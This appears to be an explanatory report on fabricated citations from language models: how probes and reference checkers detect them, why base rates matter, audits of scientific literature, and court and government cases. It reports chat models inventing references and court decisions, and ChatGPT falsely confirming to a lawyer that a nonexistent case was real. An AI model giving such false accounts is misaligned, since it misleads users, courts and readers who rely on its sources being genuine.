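A second model can help detect self-consistent errors, which a model repeats when asked the same question again, because different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B made the same self-consistent error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made one. Tan and colleagues applied this finding to probes, small programs trained to recognise errors from a model's internal activity. When trained and tested on the same kind of question, probes that used only the answering model had AUCs between 0.75 and 0.86 on self-consistent errors.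 Adding the activity of a second model that had read the answer raised the range to between 0.81 and 0.93.

Naser found that agreement also helps to identify real references. When at least three of the ten models he tested cited the same work, it was real in 95.6% of cases. When one model repeated a reference in at least two of three runs, the reference was real in 88.9% of cases. But models tend to cite famous papers, so a filter that requires agreement probably discards many real references to less famous papers.

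Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built a probe that works while the model is writing. For each token, it calculates

p = σ(w · h + b),

where h is a list of numbers describing the model's internal state, w and b are values learnt from examples, and σ converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1. A name, date or citation gets the highest score of any of its tokens. This requires almost no extra computation, so a chat program could highlight a doubtful name as it appears.

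On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, the probe had an AUC of 0.87, or 0.90 when the researchers also adjusted the model slightly. A version of semantic entropy adapted to long texts scored 0.71. However, the researchers trained the probe on labels that Claude Sonnet 4 assigned after searching the web. When they planted errors in Wikipedia passages, this labelling procedure found 80.6% of the errors and wrongly marked 15.8% of the unchanged details as errors. Probes also need access to a model's internal activity, which companies do not normally give users of commercial chat models.

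*FACTUM* (2026) applies a similar approach to models with retrieval. It looks for internal signals that distinguish a correct citation from a wrong one.

### How a reference checker works

A checker can test a reference without information about how a model produced it, or whether a model produced it at all. *Hallucination Detector* (Neralla, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a free checker on the website AtomGPT whose design is easy to follow.

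A small language model first splits the reference into title, authors, journal and year. The program sends a query to Semantic Scholar, an index of more than 200 million papers, and receives the closest matches. It scores each match from 0 to 100 on the similarity of the title, s(t), the share of the cited authors' surnames that appear in the real list, s(a), and the similarity of the journal's name, s(j). The overall score is

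S = 0.60 s(t) + 0.25 s(a) + 0.15 s(j).

The program keeps the match with the highest score, S. It labels the reference "verified" if S is at least 80, "partial" if S is at least 60 but below 80, and "likely hallucinated" if S is below 60. The year does not count towards the score.

Neralla and colleagues tested the tool on the 100 faulty references from NeurIPS papers that Ansari had classified. It labelled 66 "likely hallucinated", 28 "partial" and 6 "verified". They report a detection rate of 94% by counting the first two labels as detections, but the rate is 66% if only "likely hallucinated" counts.

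Checking the authors' names revealed most of the fabrications. References labelled "likely hallucinated" had an average author score of only 3.5. Titles were much less useful, because references labelled "partial" still had an average title score of 93.6. Yet the formula gives the title more than twice the weight of the authors.

This weighting contributed to the misses, as did a rule for missing information. If the program finds no authors or journal in a reference, it substitutes the title score. One faulty reference had a perfect title score, an author score of 33.3 and no journal, so its overall score was

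0.60 × 100 + 0.25 × 33.3 + 0.15 × 100 = 83.3,

and it passed as "verified". If it had named a completely different journal, it would have scored 68.3 and been only "partial". The invented article in the sample answer has no authors either. It would pass if the program found a real article in the same journal with a title score of 77.

The test included no real references, so it does not measure how often the checker rejects them. Neralla and colleagues point out that a program that flagged everything would have scored 100%. GPTZero's checker had already caught all hundred references, so the set may leave out the fabrications that are hardest for programs to find. Results can also change between runs, because the language model does not always split a reference the same way.

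### Other checkers and their accuracy

*Detecting Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Model Outputs (Student Abstract)* (Misra and Udandarao, AAAI 2026) presents a benchmark of about 200 references from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick, each labelled valid, partially valid or hallucinated. Misra and Udandarao's checker first searches databases for the exact title and first author. If that fails, it searches for similar references, and a small language model compares them with the reference being checked.

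The exact search detected about 65% of the hallucinated references, and searching for similar ones raised this to about 75%. With the language model added, about 80% of the references that the checker called hallucinated really were. The first two figures measure recall and the last measures precision, so they can't be compared directly. The sample is also tiny. Misra and Udandarao report that 12% to 21% of each model's references were hallucinated, which amounts to roughly 30 references in all.

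*CiteAudit*, by Shi and colleagues, is much larger and includes its own checker. The checker first compares a reference with those it has already verified and accepts it if the match is close enough. This saves time, but it might also let through a copy of a verified reference with one wrong author. If there is no close match, the checker searches the web, and a language model compares each field of the reference with the search results. If the result is still unclear, the checker looks for the official record on Google Scholar and publishers' pages.

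Shi and colleagues tested the checker on references they had altered or invented and on faulty references from real manuscripts. They count a reference as faulty if even one field is wrong.

| | Artificial errors | Real errors |
|---|---|---|
| References tested | 6,086 | 3,356 |
| Share that were faulty | 41% | 14% |
| Faulty references caught | 97.1% | 95.1% |
| Correct references wrongly flagged | 3.8% | 5.2% |
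| Flags that were right | 94.7% | 74.9% |

Shi and colleagues argue that the artificial errors resemble real ones, partly because GPTZero caught 72% of the faulty references in each set. But it also wrongly flagged 17% of the correct references in the artificial set and 47% in the real one. This false alarm rate rose from 0% to 48% for GPT-5.2 and fell from 94% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A good result on artificial references is therefore a poor guide to how many false alarms a checker will raise in practice.

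General chat models can do very badly at this task even when they have web search. Xu and colleagues gave 13 models 50 valid and 50 invalid references, and the models classified an average of only 38% correctly. The best, ERNIE, reached 56% by rejecting nearly everything, including 44 of the 50 valid references. Shi and colleagues noticed that chat models did not reliably search even when told to, which may partly explain such results.

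Kim and colleagues found a better way to combine databases with a language model. Their program, bibtex-updater, checks every reference first and passes only the uncertain ones to a model with search tools. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model, this method caught 99.0% of the false references and wrongly flagged 3.7% of the real ones. When Sonnet instead checked every reference, with the program available as an optional tool, it wrongly flagged 43.1% of the real ones. Kim and colleagues treat the better result as an upper limit because they developed the program alongside the benchmark.

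They also recommend that a checker flag a reference only if several databases lack it or a record contradicts it. Some caution is necessary even then. Naser's check used three databases, but a model with web search judged 8 of 75 rejected references to be real.

*Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) reports that several commercial citation checkers return only "real" or "fake" without naming the wrong field. This matters because a writer who has mistyped a year needs different advice from one whose source does not exist.

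### Why the base rate matters

The base rate is the share of fabricated references in a collection before any check. Suppose it is b, and a checker catches a share r of the fabricated references and wrongly flags a share f of the real ones. The share of its flags that are right is

rb / (rb + f(1 − b)).

Suppose a hypothetical checker catches 95% of fabrications and wrongly flags 1% of real references, a much lower false alarm rate than any of the checkers above achieved on real manuscripts. An editor might run it on papers in which 0.3% of the references are fabricated, and a student might run it on references from a chatbot that invents 40% of them. The table shows the results for both cases per million references.

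| | 0.3% fabricated | 40% fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated references | 3,000 | 400,000 |
| Fabricated references caught | 2,850 | 380,000 |
| Real references wrongly flagged | 9,970 | 6,000 |
| Flags that are right | 22% | 98% |
| Unflagged references that are fabricated | 0.015% | 3.3% |

For the editor, nearly four in five flags are false alarms, so a flag is not proof that a reference is fabricated. The checker is still useful because it narrows a million references to 12,820 that a person needs to check. The student can trust almost every flag but should be less confident about the references that pass, since about one in 30 of them is fabricated.

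For 90% of the editor's flags to be right, the checker could wrongly flag only about 1 in 3,100 real references. The lowest rate of wrong flags in Kim and colleagues' main test was 3.7%, more than a hundred times that. They calculate that if 2% of references are fabricated, only about 16% of the flags from the best independent checker they tested would be right. By the same formula, about 35% of the flags from their own combined system would be right. They therefore advise treating a flag as a reason for a person to check the reference, especially because a flag amounts to an accusation against a named author.

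The base rate also explains most of the difference between Shi and colleagues' two tests. Even if their checker had performed as well on the real errors as on the artificial ones, the share of its flags that were correct would have fallen from 94.7% to about 80%.

### Whether the source supports the claim

A tool that caught every invented reference would still miss real sources that don't support the claims they are cited for. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues that tested seven models for this problem. Between 50% and 90% of the responses were not fully supported by the sources they cited. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support.

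Programs that check whether a source supports a claim usually give both to a language model, which returns a verdict. The model needs precise instructions. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which tests medical answers that quote clinical guidelines, the judging model may use only the quotation as evidence. It must return "contradicted" if the quotation contradicts any part of the claim, and it must choose the less favourable verdict if it cannot decide between two.

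The judge must also distinguish a claim that overstates the source from one that adds to it. Suppose the quotation describes the 1997 proof of the four-colour theorem as simpler than Appel and Haken's. An answer that calls the proof simple enough to check by hand overstates this, while an answer that mentions 663 configurations adds a detail that isn't in the quotation.

*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) gives the example of a calculus textbook cited for the claim that a Taylor series is a finite sum. The source is relevant, but the claim is false because the series is infinite. The study compared eight language models as judges on 624 pairs of claims and sources, and found no statistically clear difference between them in judging factual support. A cheaper model may therefore be good enough, although a larger sample might have revealed a difference. Six language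 models proposed the verdicts for the answer key before a person reviewed them, so an error shared by all six could have survived.

Judging a claim against a whole paper is much harder than judging it against a short passage. *Peerify* (2026) tests judges on claims that peer reviewers made about manuscripts. The judge must label each claim as supported, partly supported, contradicted or impossible to determine. Results are reported as macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives every label equal weight, so a judge cannot do well by always choosing the most common label. The best language models scored only 0.45 to 0.50. Smaller programs trained to recognise whether one sentence implies another scored no higher than 0.24, and one of them scored 0.226 even though 51% of its verdicts were right.

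Reviewers often complain that something is missing from a paper, and a judge has to read the whole paper to confirm the complaint. Specific questions seem easier to answer. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* cites a study in which GPT-4 Turbo answered eight set questions about journal articles on weather modelling with 86% to 98% accuracy.

*OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested the citations that AI agents gave when answering unsolved biomedical questions. Nearly all the cited works existed, but GLM-5.1 rated 15.9% of them as not supporting the claim, and Claude Opus 4.7 rated 10.6% that way. GLM-5.1 rated only 41% of DeepSeek-V4's citations and 30% of Qwen3.6's as giving full support, and most of the others as giving partial support.

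These judges read only titles and abstracts, so they probably underestimated how often sources fully supported the claims. For example, such a judge could not confirm that the 1997 proof used 633 configurations.

A judge with too little text can also accept references it should reject. *AstaBench* (2025), a benchmark for research agents, instructs its judge to accept a reference that comes with only a title if the title suggests that the paper is relevant. Under this rule, a nonexistent article titled "A computer-free discharging proof of the four-colour theorem" would count as support for the claim that somebody has found such a proof. A program therefore has to confirm that a work exists and obtain its text before a verdict on support is reliable.

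## Fabricated references in papers, courts and official reports

Journals usually leave it to authors to make sure that the works they cite exist. References to nonexistent works have become much more common in print since chat models began to write them, and have also appeared in court filings and government reports. Two audits from May 2026 measured this increase in scientific papers, but one found a rate in biomedical papers about twenty times as high as the other did.

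### The rise in titles that match nothing

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from January 2020 to August 2025. (This is a different Zhao from the one who tested prompts for recent work.) The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv (biology preprints), SSRN (working papers in law and the social sciences) and a random 10% sample of PubMed Central (PMC), an archive of published biomedical articles.

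A program first looked up each title in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two large indexes of research, and matched 95.1%. Many of the others were websites and other non-academic sources, or titles that the program had extracted badly. A language model removed the non-academic sources and cleaned up the bad titles, which left 1.54% unmatched. The program then searched for these in Google Scholar.

A title that still had no match could belong to a real work that the indexes lack, so the researchers did not try to decide which references a model had invented. The unmatched share was fairly stable until late 2022, and they counted only the later increase as hallucinated. If the share was u₀ before language models and uₜ in a later month with N references, the estimate for that month is in essence

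N × (uₜ − u₀).

| Repository | References checked | Estimated rate, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The PMC number seems to be scaled up from the sample to the whole archive. Zhao and colleagues estimate a total of 146,932 for 2025, assuming that the trends continued to the end of the year. Nearly two thirds of the August figure comes from PMC, so the total depends heavily on the one rate that the other audit gives reason to doubt.

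The team describes the total as conservative because it excludes corrupted references that have the right title. The total could still be too high if ordinary mismatches became more common after 2022 for some other reason. An increase of 0.1 percentage points in such mismatches would account for half of bioRxiv's rate. But the rise appeared in four collections whose references the team obtained in different ways, so a technical fault is unlikely to explain most of it.

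Most affected papers contain only a few such references. The share of arXiv papers with a small proportion of unmatched references (up to 10%) rose by 3.6 percentage points over the period, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by 0.1 points. Editors therefore can't expect to find the problem only in obviously worthless manuscripts. SSRN is a partial exception, since the share with at least half unmatched rose there by 2 points.

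### Who cites them and who gets the credit

The researchers did not know which unmatched references were hallucinated, so they gave each one a probability based on how far the unmatched share at that time exceeded the old level. On arXiv, last authors on papers with hallucinated references had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than last authors on other papers from the same field and month. The gap was 73% on SSRN and 27% in PMC. It had closed by 2025 because the first group had increased its output much faster.

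People who wrote alone or in small teams also had higher rates of fabricated references. An experienced researcher is more likely to notice an unfamiliar title in their own field, and a larger team has more people who might notice one.

Authors named in hallucinated references on arXiv were 22% less likely to match a known researcher than authors named in real references. Those who did match had published 69% more papers and received 58% more citations than authors named in comparable real references. Their names were also 6.4 percentage points more likely to be male.

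A nonexistent paper adds little to a famous researcher's reputation. However, the real references in papers containing fabricated ones also favoured prominent authors. Zhao and colleagues suspect that models recommended many of these real references too, which would shift credit to prominent authors on a larger scale. The pattern could also arise because inexperienced authors mostly know the famous work in their field.

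Existing checks stop only some of these references. In 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected, the rate of nonexistent references reached 2.2% by August 2025, more than four times the rate in accepted manuscripts. An estimated 78.8% of nonexistent references still got through, because moderators do not routinely check reference lists.

Peer review did no better at removing them. The researchers checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained. Some of these may be real works missing from the indexes, which authors would have had no reason to remove, so the figure may overstate the share of fabrications that journals miss.

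### One in 277 biomedical papers

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, who also led the test of 26 models described earlier, published the other audit with four colleagues as a letter in *The Lancet*. He describes in CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find* how an AI program inserted an invented reference into one of his own papers while he was using it to polish the text. The reference passed several layers of review before an editor noticed it.

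The audit covered 2.5 million papers that appeared in the open-access part of PMC between January 2023 and 18 February 2026. Of their 125.6 million references, 97.1 million had a PubMed number and were eligible. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), a program retrieved the record for each number and compared it with the reference. If the two disagreed, the program filtered out false alarms, then searched for the cited title in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. The audit counted a reference as fabricated if none of them contained its title, and only as an error if the title was real but the number was wrong.

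By this definition, 4,046 references in 2,810 papers were fabricated.

| Period | Papers with a fabricated reference | Fabricated references per 10,000 papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | About 4 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 | 51.3 in the last quarter |
| 1 January to 18 February 2026 | 1 in 277 | 56.9 |

About 91% of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references. In a paper on a form of bladder surgery, however, 18 of the 30 references checked were fabricated, and each was on the paper's narrow subject and credited to real urologists. Review articles had a fabrication rate 57% higher than other papers, which is worrying because doctors' guidelines often rely on reviews.

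The team estimated its system's precision at 91%, so about 360 of the 4,046 references may be real. In Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews, calls the findings serious but complains that the letter gives too little detail about its methods. She argues that confidence in the result depends on how the team designed and tested the AI system that helped to separate fabrications from formatting errors.

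### Why the two rates differ

The two results look closer than they are. One in 277 papers is 0.36%, and Zhao and colleagues' rate for PMC is 0.27%, but the first is a share of papers and the second a share of references. The papers in the *Lancet* audit had an average of about 39 references with a PubMed number. The rate for late 2025 is therefore

51.3 / (10,000 × 39.3) ≈ 0.013%

of the references checked, about a twentieth of 0.27%.

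The two audits' rates probably differ mainly because the *Lancet* audit left out the 23% of references that had no PubMed number. A work that does not exist has no record in PubMed, so most fabricated references should fall into that group. Suppose 27 in every 10,000 references are fabricated, as the higher rate implies. About 7,700 of the 10,000 would have a PubMed number, and at the lower rate only one of those would be fabricated. The other 26 would be among the remaining 2,300, a high but believable rate of about 1.1%. Both audits could therefore be right about the references they checked.

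*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) compares the two audits and describes references with either a DOI or a PubMed number as eligible. Other accounts, including Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026), mention only the PubMed number.

A reader who commented on Retraction Watch's article suggested that invented works had PubMed numbers because publishers' or PMC's own software had attached the number of the closest match. The same reader described a 2025 article in a materials science journal, outside the scope of the audit, with at least nine apparently invented references whose DOIs did not resolve.

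The rates also differ because the studies define fabrication differently. The *Lancet* team looked for individual fabrications, and its program searched for a reference's title only after the reference had failed a comparison and several filters. The filters reduce false alarms but may also discard some fabrications, and the team did not measure how many it missed. Zhao and colleagues counted all unmatched titles in excess of the earlier level. These may include real works whose titles a model had reworded, which are corrupted references in this report's terms.

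A third estimate supports the view that the *Lancet* audit missed many fabricated references. For *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), *Nature*'s news team and the company Grounded AI examined more than 4,000 publications from 2025 by five large publishers. Journalists checked by hand the 100 publications that Grounded AI's program ranked as most suspicious. Of these, 65 had at least one reference to a work that did not seem to exist, 22 had only real references, and 13 were unclear.

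Sixty-five in 4,000 is 1.6% of publications, about seven times the *Lancet* audit's share for 2025. The comparison is only approximate because the sample covered all subjects, not just medicine. If 1.6% of that year's roughly 7 million scholarly publications were affected, the total would be more than 110,000. The journalists did not check several hundred less suspicious publications, so the true share in the sample was probably higher.

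The higher estimate is probably the better guide to the overall scale of the problem, but the *Lancet* audit is stronger evidence that particular references are false.

### How much of the rise is due to language models

Papers cited nonexistent work before ChatGPT was released. Xu and colleagues found that a USENIX Security 2022 paper cited an article called "Heimdallr: Scalable enclaves for modular applications". They checked the complete proceedings named in the reference, and the article was not there.

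The *Lancet* audit relies mainly on timing to link fabricated references to language models. Topaz and his colleagues point out that papers take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, so text written with the models that spread in late 2022 and 2023 would appear in PMC from mid-2024. They also mention changes in indexing and the growth of paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts. For example, the same two authors appeared on 11 papers in one surgical journal in 2025, which together contained 15 fabricated references. The audit cannot determine what caused any particular fabricated reference, and a paper mill may well use a language model too.

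Publication delays cannot fully explain the timing, because the steepest rise also began in mid-2024 on arXiv, where papers usually appear within days. Zhao and colleagues suggest that researchers first used chat models to improve their prose and only later to collect references, when the models gained search functions and research assistants.

Papers whose abstracts showed stronger signs of AI-assisted writing also had more hallucinated references, with a correlation of 0.44 across arXiv's subfields. Careless authors might both use more AI and check fewer references, so the correlation does not prove that the models wrote the references. But together with the timing, it makes language models the most likely cause of most of the increase.

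In a few cases, authors have confirmed that a fabricated reference came from a language model. The computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac received a Google Scholar alert that an article in the *International Dental Journal* had cited him. The cited title resembled that of one of his preprints, but the reference gave the journal as *Nature*, and the DOI did not lead to the preprint. One of the article's authors told *Nature*'s reporters that ChatGPT had suggested the reference and that the team had added it by accident.

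### Expert reviewers at AI conferences

Knowing how language models work does not seem to protect people from the models' errors. After NeurIPS 2025, GPTZero scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers, and its staff confirmed the hundred faulty references that Ansari later classified. They came from 53 papers, about 1% of those accepted, although three to five experts had reviewed each paper. The conference's board said in a statement, quoted in the blog post *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), that reviewers were told that year to flag hallucinations.

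Other counts are higher. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) cites a study by Russinovich and colleagues, who used an automatic checker on papers from NeurIPS and USENIX Security in 2025. About one in twenty papers had at least two references that were probably fabricated. The difference from GPTZero's figure may be partly due to differences in how much people checked by hand.

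At three computational linguistics conferences, *HalluCitation Matters* found potentially hallucinated references in 2.6% of papers from 2025, up from about 0.3% in 2024.

### False entries in scholarly databases

Once a paper with a fabricated reference is in print, Google Scholar may list the invented work, and readers can then take the listing as evidence that the work exists. Zhao and colleagues found that such entries have increased steeply since 2024 in all four repositories.

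Their own method is vulnerable to this problem. Its last step accepts a title as real if Google Scholar consistently shows that several papers have cited it. This rule sensibly allows for old books and obscure reports, but it also accepts an invented work if several authors have copied the citation. As false entries accumulate, an audit that uses this rule will undercount invented references.

The same is true for someone checking a single reference. Suppose that the reader initially gives a work a probability p of being real, that a search finds real works with probability c, and that it finds nonexistent ones with probability h. After a successful search, the probability that the work is real is

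pc / (pc + (1 − p)h).

Suppose half of the references being checked are real, and a search finds 95% of the real ones. If the search never returns a match for a fabricated reference, a match proves that the reference is real. If it returns a match for 20% of fabricated references, a matched reference has only an 83% chance of being real. Nobody has measured this false-match rate for Google Scholar, but it should be close to zero for a reader who insists on reaching the publisher's page.

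In Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026), Topaz says that other papers now cite some of the fabricated references found in the *Lancet* audit, and that these references appear in systematic reviews. Better models would not remove them from the literature, and future models may learn them from open-access papers, as Ansari suspects happened with the "Neuralrgb-d" reference.

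### Courts and official reports

Court filings, unlike papers, face an opponent with a strong reason to look up every source. In 2023 lawyers for Roberto Mata, who was suing the airline Avianca over an injury, filed a brief in a federal court in New York citing at least six court decisions that did not exist. Avianca's lawyers told the court they could not find them. When the judge, Kevin Castel, ordered Mata's lawyers to produce the decisions, they submitted texts written by ChatGPT, which had also invented the citations.

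Steven Schwartz, who had done the research, had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it had answered that it was. In June 2023 Judge Castel ordered Schwartz, a colleague and their firm to pay $5,000 and to write to the judges whose names appeared on the fake decisions. His ruling blamed the lawyers in large part for standing by the cases after others had questioned them.

The case was reported around the world, but it did not end the practice. By the end of 2025 the researcher Damien Charlotin had collected several hundred court decisions worldwide involving AI-invented material. In April 2026 *The New York Times* reported that Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the best-known American law firms, had blamed AI hallucinations for errors in a court filing. Many more lawyers now use chat models and many more opponents know to check for invented material, so these cases do not show that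 sanctions have no effect.

Official reports have no opposing party to check their references, so whether fabricated ones are found depends on who happens to read the report. In May 2025 a US government commission under the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published a report on children's health. Reporters at the news site NOTUS checked its references, contacted people named as authors, and found seven sources that did not exist. Katherine Keyes, an epidemiologist at Columbia, told them that she had not written the paper on adolescents' mental health that the report credited to her. The White House blamed formatting problems and posted a corrected version. Other journalists noticed that some web addresses in the report's references contained a marker that OpenAI's software adds, which is unusually direct evidence of where a reference came from.

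Christopher Rudge, a law academic at the University of Sydney, read a report on the welfare system that the consultancy Deloitte had written for the Australian government. The report credited one of his colleagues with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. Deloitte corrected the report and, according to Ansari, refunded 98,000 Australian dollars. Retraction Watch reported at least 14 fabricated references in a World Bank paper on obesity.

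Rudge, Keyes and Cabanac recognised false references because they knew the work of the people named. That would not work for a reference credited to an invented author. Zhao and colleagues expect fabrication to be more common outside science, where no comparable index of sources exists. This is plausible, but no one has audited government reports on a similar scale to test it.

### Correct, retract or reject

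Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers when Topaz and his colleagues finished their audit. People who study research integrity disagree about what publishers should do. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, both former editors of medical journals, argue in a commentary on the audit that publishers should retract such papers, because authors are responsible for everything in them. Topaz prefers a correction for one or two incidental fabricated references, many of which he considers honest mistakes, and retraction when a paper's conclusions depend on fabricated references.

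David Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini make a similar distinction in *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* (2026). In most articles references are not data, so inventing one does not meet the usual definition of data fabrication. But in a review or a study of citation patterns, the cited works are the data, and citing a nonexistent one can be misconduct. PLOS, a publisher, adds that misconduct requires intent, which the author's institution must judge.

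This approach is fair to authors, but someone has to work out what each reference contributes to the paper. Automatic retraction would be much quicker, and critics of leniency argue that a reference to a nonexistent work proves the author never read it. That is hard to dispute if the work was invented, but less certain if a chat model changed the details of a real work while formatting the reference list, so an editor should at least establish which happened.

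Screening before publication avoids some of these disputes. Alison Johnston, an editor of the *Review of International Political Economy*, rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references, and she bars their authors from resubmitting the work. The publisher Frontiers says its software flags possible reference problems in about 5% of manuscripts, though some are harmless.

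The best evidence that screening works comes from Grounded AI, which sells it. Its chief executive told Naddaf and Quill that the program flags about ten times as many problematic citations in submissions as in published work, so publishers must be catching most of them. However, journals also reject many weak manuscripts for other reasons, and those may contain more fabricated references. Because rejecting a manuscript keeps out all its references, this could also explain how journals publish fewer fabrications than they receive, even though they leave in 85.3% of those in the preprints they accept.

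Conferences have been stricter. ICLR, another leading AI conference, treats hallucinated references as a breach of its code of ethics and rejects papers without further review if they contain any. For the 2026 conference, GPTZero screened more than 700,000 citations and flagged 9,000 for people to check. The flagged citations came from about 1,000 manuscripts, but the organisers would not say how many they rejected.

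In 2026, the computational linguistics conference ACL rejected more than 100 papers it had already accepted because they cited nonexistent works. It found the citations during its final checks, and senior organisers confirmed each case by hand before the rejections. Authors who want to resubmit have to go through the normal process again.

Human confirmation matters because the available programs make many mistakes. Badalova and Mayr tested five free checkers on 104 references, 33 of them faulty. RefChecker caught the most faulty references, 32, but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound ones. HalluCiteChecker wrongly flagged only 20 but missed 15 of the faulty ones. A conference that rejected papers based only on either program's results would punish many careful authors.

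In May 2026 arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who submit papers with clear signs of unchecked AI output. Its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described the threshold to CERN Courier (2026) as "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation". Such evidence includes hallucinated references and a chat model's comments left in the text. After the ban, an author's papers must be accepted elsewhere before they can be submitted to arXiv, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

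Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research integrity specialists welcomed the rule but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale. Zhao and colleagues' results partly support this doubt, since most nonexistent references passed moderation before the ban. The ban is also likely to affect inexperienced authors and small teams most, because they cite such references more often. A high standard of proof protects them from false accusations, but it also lets many fabrications through. Neither audit can show whether the threat of a ban has made authors more careful, because one audit's data end in August 2025 and the other's in February 2026.
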